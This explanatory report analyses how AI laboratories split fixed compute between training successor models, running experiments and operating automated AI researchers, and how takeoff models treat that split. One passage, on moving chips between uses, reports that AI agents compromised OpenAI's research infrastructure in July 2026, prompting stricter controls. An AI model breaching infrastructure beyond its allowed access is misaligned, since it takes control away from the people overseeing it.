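# Dividing Fixed Compute Between Training the Next AI Model and Running Automated AI Researchers

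## Why training and research draw on the same chips

Compute contention is competition for computer chips within companies that develop artificial intelligence. A chip that is training the next AI model cannot also run the AI systems that do the company's research, or the experiments those systems need. The competition was milder when people did all the research. Training runs and experiments already competed for chips, but automated researchers need chips to run as well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

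### Training, inference and experiments

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. For leading models, the long first phase, pretraining, can occupy large data centres for months. Post-training then improves the resulting base model, today mostly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

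Inference is running a model once its weights exist. An automated AI researcher is a running copy of a model that does AI research, so it uses chips for inference. Experiments are test runs that show which algorithms work. An experiment is often a small training run, but the laboratory keeps the result and discards the weights.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose an automated researcher thinks of a change to the way a model handles long texts. It writes the code and launches trial runs at several sizes, with and without the change. The changed version reaches the same performance with a fifth less computation, and the gain holds up as the models grow. The laboratory combines this change with a few dozen others and trains a successor model. It then loads the successor's weights onto the research chips in place of the old model's, so a better researcher continues the search for improved algorithms.

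Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University. In the software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, with no new hardware. If the loop makes progress faster and faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

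*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a loop in which algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine a model's capabilities, and those capabilities in turn affect how fast efficiency improves. The paper defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one such measure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

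Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the research institute Epoch AI, describes it as the physical computation that would have been needed for the same performance without algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train an equally good model on half the chips, or use all of them to train a model with twice the effective compute. A single multiplier is a rough measure, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones.

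### The budget

At any moment a laboratory's working chips satisfy an identity:

**H = T + E + K + V**

H is total compute, T is training compute, E is experiment compute, K is research inference (running the automated researchers), and V is the compute used to serve customers and monitor the AI systems. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The same identity holds over a period if each term is measured in chip-days.

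The letters T, E and K come from Cunningham and colleagues, who found no public data on K. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also separates training from experiments, and applies its efficiency multiplier to training compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, background research for a scenario of rapid AI progress, divides compute more finely, with separate headings for post-training and for synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce. Here both count as T when they help build the successor, even though much of the work is technically inference, because compute is classified by its purpose.

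The training share, s, is T / (T + E + K). A company with a million H100-equivalents might use 300,000 of them for serving customers and monitoring. If s is 0.4, 280,000 of the remaining 700,000 train the successor and 420,000 do research. If H and V stay fixed, every chip added to T comes out of E or K.

### How a training cluster becomes a workforce

Copying a model's weights takes almost no compute because the weights are just a file, but running the copy takes chips. The chips have to hold the weights in memory and do a new round of arithmetic with them for every word the copy produces. Many copies can share one loaded set of weights, which saves memory, but each still needs its own arithmetic. The number of automated researchers a laboratory can run is therefore limited by the chips it has available for them.

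Training a leading model takes far more computation than running a single copy of it, so a cluster able to train one could afterwards run many copies at once. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that it could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second.

A separate rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running the model takes about two. Let D be the number of training tokens, t the length of the training run in seconds and v the speed of one copy in tokens per second. The model's size cancels out, and the cluster that trained the model can run 3D/(vt) copies at once. With 20 trillion tokens, a 90-day run and 13 tokens a second, that is about 600,000 copies. The true number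 would be lower, because the calculation generously assumes that chips are as efficient at producing text as at training.

The ratio also rises with scale. Under the scaling rule Eth and Davidson use, a hundredfold increase in training compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run. But if the training run takes the same time, the cluster is a hundred times as big, so it can run ten times as many copies.

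Chan and colleagues instead estimate the number of automated researchers from inference capacity. OpenAI alone can produce on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives 20 million researchers, an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low.

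Both estimates assume that expert-level AI will need about as little compute to run as today's models, which may not be true. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. In either case, the workforce needs chips to run, so it would disappear if the cluster went back to training.

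### Improvements that need a new model and improvements that don't

Some discoveries can help the automated researchers immediately. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists better prompts, better use of tools, and quantization, which reduces the computing resources needed for inference by storing numbers with fewer digits. If a new inference method halves the compute each copy needs, the laboratory can run twice as many researchers on the same chips the same day.

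A new architecture, by contrast, does not help the researchers until someone trains a model that uses it, because the old weights were fitted to the old design. The same is true of better pretraining data or a better training algorithm. Chan and colleagues say that training efficiency gains produce better researchers, whereas inference efficiency gains produce more of them.

Post-training is an intermediate case because it requires training but starts from an existing base model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind (fine-tuning, prompting and software built around the model) often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute in particular domains.

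How much training and research compete for chips depends on the mix of improvements that take effect at once and those that require a new model. If every improvement took effect at once, the laboratory would have no reason to train a successor, and s could be zero. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, research without training would produce discoveries that made nobody more productive. Instant gains seem to be substantial, though the evidence is indirect. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. More chips alone can't explain the faster growth in agent capacity.

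### Returns to research effort and parallel returns

Better AI speeds up the search for algorithms, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these effects as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort includes all the research done so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

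Eth and Davidson illustrate the balance with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers with two AIs at work, and the one after that takes eighteen with four, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory an unlimited number of them fit into eight months. In the long run, these cases correspond to an r of about 0.6 and about 1.7. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

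The example has no retraining in it. Each doubling reaches the hardware as soon as the last paper is finished.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson guess between 1 and 4 from historical data, then lower that to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. The correction matters because past software progress happened while researchers had more chips every year, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

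Parallel returns, λ (lambda), describe how much research speeds up when more effort is applied at the same time. Multiplying the effort by some number multiplies the speed of research by that number to the power λ. With λ at 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, because researchers working side by side duplicate work and wait for each other, so thirty times the effort gives 30^0.6, or about 7.7, times the speed. That figure requires experiment compute to grow along with the researchers. When experiment compute stays fixed, research in their model is only 2.8 times as fast.

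They also say they know of no good evidence for the value of the exponent λ. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.4, which would mean that doubling the effort more than doubles the speed. It's hard to see why that would hold for millions of copies of one model. Still, the spread of estimates shows how little anyone knows about λ.

### What contention is, and what it is not

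Compute contention exists when total compute and the compute for customers and monitoring are fixed, and one more chip-hour of training displaces a chip-hour of experiments or research inference that would have produced something useful. The budget identity alone does not create this conflict, because moving a chip from research to training loses nothing useful if research had no use for it.

Other limits can also slow progress, and they call for different remedies. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 100,000 chips to divide between training and research. Each automated researcher uses one chip, and its experiments use four more.

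| What binds | The laboratory's situation | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compute contention | Research could use 80,000 chips, and a 100-day training run needs 60,000. Either fits alone, but together they need 140,000. | Shrinking one of the two activities |
| Too little experiment compute for the available labour | No training run is under way. 40,000 chips run researchers, and the other 60,000 carry experiments for only 15,000 of them. | Moving 20,000 chips from researchers to experiments |
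| The minimum time a run takes | Research has all the 80,000 chips it can use. The run has 20,000 and takes 50 days, and extra chips would not shorten it, because each update of the weights must wait for the one before. | A training method with fewer successive steps |
| Too few chips overall | Research has stopped. The successor needs 60 million chip-days, so even all 100,000 chips take 600 days. | More chips, or more efficient training |

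A laboratory under contention has enough chips for either training or research alone, but not for both at once. This is easy to mistake for a general shortage because more chips would relieve both problems. Discussions of retraining also tend to conflate contention with the minimum time a training run takes. Chan and colleagues, for instance, list limited compute for experiments and the length of training runs as separate frictions, but they do not separately list the displacement of research by training.

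Forethought's note uses a toy model that gives half the compute to research and half to continual retraining. Using all the compute for research would double the cumulative research effort in about 30 days, while using half would take about 60. How much this slows progress depends on λ, the exponent that relates research effort to the speed of progress. If λ is 1, half the effort gives half the speed. If λ is 0.6, half the effort gives 66% of the speed, so progress that would have taken 30 days takes about 45.

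## How laboratories divide their compute now

No laboratory has published how it divided its chips among training, experiments, research inference and customers in any one period. Companies have disclosed parts of this division in stock-market filings and blog posts, and outside researchers have estimated others. These figures come from different companies and years, and most of them measure dollars rather than computation. Forethought assumed an even split between training and research for a toy model, and forecasts such as AI 2027 project future shares.

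### Customers and research

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development (R&D) and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D share was larger in 2024. At Anthropic, it seems to be larger still. The company's IPO filing breaks down $8.9 billion of compute spending in the first half of 2026, most of which went to R&D. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third went to serving customers.

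The training share s excludes the chips that serve customers, so a company can move some of those chips to research and train a larger successor without changing s.

### What the final training run takes

A final training run produces the weights of a model that the company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development compute spending that went to such runs at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it was 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million, respectively.

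MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings give total spending on research and development compute but not the cost of each training run. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They divided the operations by a chip's peak speed times its utilization, the fraction of the peak it achieves in practice, to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. For example, a run of 10^24 operations takes 1.1 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilization of 25%, which costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for the computation some months before a release, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

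Neither chip utilization nor price is public, so the estimates assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. A run's estimated cost is almost five times as high at one extreme of these assumptions as at the other. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and the article gives two different utilization ranges for it, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its total leaves out spending on hardware the company owns.

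The errors are too wide to rank the three companies. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend proportionally less on experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's spending fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. The finding that final runs took less than half of the spending is much more reliable than any ranking.

The remainder went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Some of the experiments need a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

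Two adjustments would raise the 9.6%. Chips that run experiments stand idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. If the rest of OpenAI's research achieved half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of operations. The training share s also includes synthetic data for the successor, which Denain and Wu leave out of the 9.6%. In 2024, s at OpenAI was therefore probably above 10%, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

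### What running the researchers takes

These shares come from a period when automated researchers did very little. In September 2026, two days after Cunningham and colleagues reported that there was no public data on research inference, Anthropic published some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

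The 12% figure is the closest published value to K / (T + E + K), though it may not measure quite the same quantity. The share for running agents is smaller than 12% if the figure includes experiments that AI agents launched, and larger if it leaves out agents that help with projects led by people.

OpenAI has published how much its researchers use agents, but not what fraction of its compute this takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, at the list prices outside customers pay. The 90th percentile was above $7,000. The organisation's agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

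The median researcher's use cost $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026).

A rough calculation, which is not OpenAI's, turns these figures into a range for the share of compute. It needs several assumptions:

- **Headcount.** OpenAI gives no number for its research organisation, which includes managers and infrastructure staff. The calculation assumes 1,000 to 3,000 people.
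- **Average use.** A few heavy users pull the mean far above the median. The top 1% of daily users at OpenAI were already running Codex, its coding agent, for more than 60 agent-hours a day in June, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. In August the 90th percentile of spending was about 12 times the median. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities such as incomes, the mean was 6.3 times the median. The same ratio in October gives a mean of about $15,000 a day.
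- **Cost.** List prices include a profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers gross margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic. If OpenAI's are similar, inference costs it 20% to 60% of the list price.
- **Total spending.** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. If half goes to research and development, as in 2025, that part is $25 billion.

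| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the research organisation | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean use per person per day, at list prices | $2,400 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Days of use a year | 250 | 250 | 365 |
| Cost as a share of list price | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Research inference at October's rate, per year | $0.12 billion | $3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Share of all compute spending | 0.2% | 6% | 20% |
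| Share of research and development compute | 0.5% | 12% | 39% |

The low case assumes everyone uses as much as the median user, so it is almost certainly too low. The middle case agrees with Anthropic's 12% partly by luck, because a different guess about headcount or margins could easily have moved it to 5% or 25%. The mean is uncertain too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers use $23,000 a day. If that was the 90th percentile in October, the lognormal mean would be about $11,000 and the middle case 9%. All three cases also compare October's use with average spending for the year. OpenAI was probably spending more than that average by October, so the true shares would be somewhat lower.

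Prices are also a poor guide to how many chips are in use. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* announced an 80% cut in the list price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Measured by list price, a researcher who used only that model would have appeared to use a fifth as much inference the next day, while occupying the same hardware.

Counting agent-hours gives a rough check that doesn't depend on prices. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, 2,000 people would use about 50,000 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about 2,000 agents running around the clock. If each agent kept ten H100-equivalents busy, together they would occupy 20,000, a little over 1% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The middle case of the price calculation gives 1.5% of all compute spending when applied to August's figures. The two methods roughly agree, but only because ten chips per agent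 is a generous guess; one chip per agent would give about 0.1%.

Experiments therefore still seem to use most of the research and development compute at leading laboratories, so a chip moved to training today usually comes from experiments and only sometimes from an automated researcher. This could change quickly. In the middle case, research inference rose from about 3% of research and development compute in August to 12% in October, and two more fourfold increases would take it past the whole research budget. Either the growth slows or the price per unit of work falls. These estimates don't show whether 12% is close to the best share, which is a theoretical question.

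### One run and a whole fleet

Shares of spending don't show how much of a laboratory's computing capacity a single training run uses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these were the most capable models of their time.

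A million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in about 2.9 days. This assumes 40% utilization of an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, which gives about 4 × 10^20 operations a second for the million chips. The same calculation gives the following times for five laboratories' fleets, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Laboratory | Fleet at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Days for 10^26 operations |
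|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1.7 (1.3–2.3) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 1.8 (1.1–2.9) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 2.5 (1.7–3.5) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 2.9 (1.8–4.8) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4.8 (4.2–5.3) |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips, using the power each type needs and the mix Nvidia was selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, came to 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which is not a neutral source. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how Google and Meta divide their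 chips between AI research and other uses such as advertising.

The fleets have grown since then. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its fleet also quadrupled during 2026, the 2.5 days would shrink to about 15 hours.

The estimate of three days for a million chips depends a good deal on how well the run uses them. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, so a run entirely in 8-bit could take half as long. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, relays that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning. At 5% utilization, the low end of Denain and Wu's main-text range for reinforcement learning, the run would take 23 days. Kaplan's statement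 also covers only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

No laboratory could finish a successor in three days this way. That figure leaves out the experiments before the run and any runs that failed. Part of the fleet is serving customers, and the rest is spread over distant sites and different kinds of chip, which would be very hard to link for one run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would need six days for the run at 40% utilization. Extra chips also can't shorten a run below its minimum time.

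Spreading the run over 90 days is more realistic. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations would occupy about 33,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and would hardly slow the research that continued meanwhile. A run ten times as large would take more than a quarter of the fleet, and finishing that larger run in 30 days would take more than three quarters. The size of a run and the time allowed for it, both of which the laboratory chooses, therefore largely determine how much research it displaces. Present models may be small partly because the chips were more useful for research. If so, their small size doesn't show that training and research can share a fleet without competing for compute, because that competition helped keep the models small.

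### Moving chips from one use to another

Different uses also compete for chips only if the chips can be switched from one use to another and do something worthwhile there. OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 accidentally tested this.

On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with much stricter controls. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Until 6 August, most computation on its Astra class of models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

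OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI did not say so, but the other classes must have started with almost three times as many chips as Astra for a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Within a week, researchers had found other work for most of the chips they could no longer use for Astra.

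The episode is good evidence that there is other work ready for research chips when they become free. But the figures cover only reinforcement learning training and experiments, and the chips moved from this work on one class of model to the same sort of work on other classes. The analysis did not include the inference that runs OpenAI's coding agents, so the 85% figure doesn't show whether chips would move from training to running automated researchers. Such a move needs enough useful tasks for the extra researchers, enough chips for their experiments, and software that can switch a cluster from training to inference. A better test would be to pause all training and see whether the use of research agents rises.

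Allocation also doesn't measure research value, since a chip that moves from the best project to the fifth-best still counts as fully offset. The two restrictions also had rather different effects. Work shrank when OpenAI restricted a service that all its reinforcement learning shared, but moved elsewhere when it restricted one class of model. How freely compute moves therefore depends on what the other uses have in common with the one that stopped.

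### Work that fits two categories

Any published division of compute depends on how jobs are classified. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job's chip-hours and type, such as research and development, internal inference, external inference or monitoring. Such logs would fill most of the gaps in the public data, but some jobs would still fit more than one type.

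Reinforcement learning is the largest case of training compute being spent on inference, because much of its compute goes to running the model as it attempts tasks. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4 (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). If half of a successor's training compute went to reinforcement learning and 80% of that half went to the attempts, a log of chip activity would show 40% of the training compute as inference, even though its purpose is training. Because running automated researchers is also inference, a cluster set up to generate attempts could probably switch to it more easily than one set up for pretraining.

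Generating synthetic data before training raises the same difficulty. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained its o3 model on data from many runs of an older model, o1. The definition of T used here counts the compute for those runs as training compute for o3. Denain and Wu's estimates include it in the remainder, so the two methods can give quite different training shares for the same company.

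Sometimes a laboratory can't tell whether a training run is an experiment or the next model until the run is over. It might train a large model with a new architecture to find out whether the design works at full scale, and the model becomes the successor if it does. Anthropic had three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. Outsiders can't tell whether these were experiments, successors already in use inside the company, or both. A run that serves both purposes takes less away from research than its size suggests, because what researchers learn from it partly makes up for the experiments it displaces.

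Records of automated researchers' work can also become training data. Suppose an agent spends six hours finding a bug in a training program, and the laboratory later trains the successor model on a record of the session. The six hours count as research inference because the agent would have done the work anyway. Only selecting the record and training on it count as training compute. If the laboratory has the agent find the same bug fifty more times just to collect examples, those extra hours count as training. The original session contributes to both research and training but uses compute only once, so the more training data a laboratory gets from such sessions, the less compute it has to take from research to produce a successor.

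Chips built only for inference make the budget less flexible because they can't do pretraining. A laboratory might have 100,000 chips, 30,000 of them only for inference. If customers and automated researchers together need 50,000 chips for inference, 20,000 of those must be general-purpose chips, and each additional researcher takes another chip that could have been training the successor. If they need only 25,000, the laboratory has 5,000 spare inference chips and can run more researchers without slowing pretraining, although the researchers' experiments would still need general-purpose chips. If the laboratory uses the spare chips to generate attempts for the successor's reinforcement learning, adding researchers takes chips away from that training.

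## How takeoff models set the training share

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of people's mental work to doing all of it, and perhaps far more. Several groups have built numerical models of how long this would take. Each model needs an assumption about how developers divide their chips between research and training, because research finds better algorithms and training turns them into better AI. In most of these models, the division is a number or a schedule that the modellers chose, and a training run doesn't reduce the chips available for research.

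### Davidson's share of the world's chips

The approach goes back to Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The more capable AI takes more effective compute to train. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff then depends on how fast the largest training run grows:

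**effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run**

The last term is the world's spending on AI computation multiplied by the fraction of that computation that goes to the largest training run. This fraction is the framework's training share. It differs from s because it compares one run with all the AI chips in the world, so a company could raise it by acquiring more chips without changing how it divides them.

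In Davidson's model, the fraction follows a schedule. It starts to rise when investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which happens in the model once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Davidson says the fraction then rises about threefold a year until it reaches a cap, but also gives the rate as 72%, which is only a doubling each year under the continuous compounding used elsewhere in the framework. The doubling fits the other numbers better. Without help from AI, the effective compute of the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the fraction is rising and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards, a ratio of two.

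The schedule strongly affects the results. In a simplified version with no AI automation, a tenfold rise in the fraction reduces the 10,000-fold gap to a thousandfold, and closing the rest by other means takes about eight years. If the gap were only a hundredfold, the same rise would leave a tenfold gap, and takeoff would last two to three years. In the full model, takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from small gaps combined with plenty of room to raise the fraction, and from AI having already automated much of the research when takeoff begins.

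*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide to the framework, sets out separate production functions for software research, hardware research, and goods and services. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. The share of the world's compute that runs AIs on software research follows its own schedule, rising quickly after the wake-up to a cap of about 20%. Experiment compute is a separate input to software research. It has the role that machines and equipment have in other industries, and a shortage of it can hold progress back.

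Since training and research follow separate schedules, a larger training run doesn't take chips from research. Compute that research doesn't use goes to the rest of the economy. Davidson had some reason to treat chips for running AI as plentiful. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as automated only when there is enough compute for AIs to replace everyone who does it, and in the simulations this requirement rarely delayed automation.

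The model also leaves out the time it takes to train and deploy an AI, as well as sudden jumps in capability. Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for both. The median stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. The two adjustments have opposite effects, so these figures don't show how much the training and deployment lags alone matter.

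### The planner in GATE

Davidson's schedules are guesses about how investors and companies would behave. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces them with an imaginary social planner, who decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, other capital, and hardware and software research. The planner tries to maximise the present value of everyone's current and future consumption. Epoch AI's documentation describes the result as a feedback loop in which investment increases the computation for training and deploying AI.

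The planner also divides effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. If AI can do 30% of tasks, adding digital workers raises output on those tasks, but the 70% that people still do increasingly limit the economy. At some point another chip is worth more in training, where it helps produce a model that can take over one of the remaining tasks. The division is best when the last chip is worth the same in either use. This best division shifts as AI improves, and it determines how fast the largest training run grows.

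GATE is therefore the only model discussed here that derives the training share by solving an economic problem. The planner pays for research with money, as an investment alongside chips and data centres, so a larger training run takes compute from AI workers throughout the economy. In terms of the laboratory's budget, the planner trades T against V, whereas compute contention involves trading T against E and K. The planner can also order more chips, although building them quickly costs extra.

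A company's best training share could be far from the planner's. The planner normally has perfect foresight and no competitors, whereas a company might train a successor early because a rival is about to release one. GATE has optional settings in which the planner undervalues the wider benefits of research, or in which nobody knows how much compute automation will require, but neither adds competition between companies. A planner who maximises consumption also would not usually choose the share that makes AI improve fastest, because people value consumption in the meantime.

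### Loops on fixed hardware

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion comes closer to the fixed-hardware question. It tracks software efficiency, and each gain speeds up the research that produces the next. It separates researchers' work from experiments, so adding researchers helps much less when experiment compute stays fixed. But the model has no separate training budget, and discoveries do not have to wait for a training run.

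Leaving a constant training share out of a takeoff model overstates the speed of research but doesn't change whether research accelerates. Suppose a laboratory always uses 40% of its research and training compute for training, which leaves 60% for research. With λ at Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.6, research runs at 0.6^0.6, or 74%, of the speed it would reach with every chip. Every doubling of efficiency is slowed by this same factor, so the ratio between one doubling time and the next stays the same. In a loop of this kind, a doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of the next one by 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)). At their median r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, whatever the constant training share is.

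Even the 74% may need no correction. If a modeller takes the starting speed of progress from a real laboratory, that speed already reflects the compute the laboratory was using to train models. A takeoff model without a training share is then wrong only if the share changes, or if improvements have to wait for a training run to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose notation (T, E and K) the budget uses, represent the three uses separately. T affects how capable the AI is, while E and K affect the speed of research. In their baseline all three stay constant, so any acceleration has to come from software.

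Fixed inputs make the loop easier to study, but they leave out the choice of how to divide compute. Doubling T in such a model while holding E and K constant improves the AI without taking chips from research, because the extra chips come from outside the model. To represent the trade-off, the modeller has to add the budget as a constraint and take each extra training chip from E or K. A reader can calculate a training share from the baseline's inputs, but nothing in the baseline makes one share better than another.

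### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, released a more detailed model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It divides progress into stages. AI first takes over coding. It then matches the best people at research taste, which means choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, it improves itself without human researchers. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's model, this one lets a company's supply of chips grow, though software still provides most of the progress in most simulations.

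The model gives fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. The shares enter at different points in the loop:

- Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines how much coding AI can automate and how good its research taste is.
- The compute for automated coders, together with human programmers, provides coding labour.
- Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company gets through. Doubling only one of them helps less than doubling both.
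- The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which raises software efficiency. Each further gain is harder to find.

Training therefore takes a constant share of compute from research in this model, so starting or finishing a run doesn't change how many chips research has. If the modellers moved ten percentage points of compute from experiments to training, the AI would be more capable but would have fewer experiments to learn from.

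The original version had no separate training runs. As soon as research doubled software efficiency, effective compute doubled and the automated researchers improved. If efficiency doubles every two months and a training run takes four months, a newly trained model would use algorithms only a quarter as efficient as the latest ones. In the simulation, however, the researchers would already have benefited from the latest algorithms.

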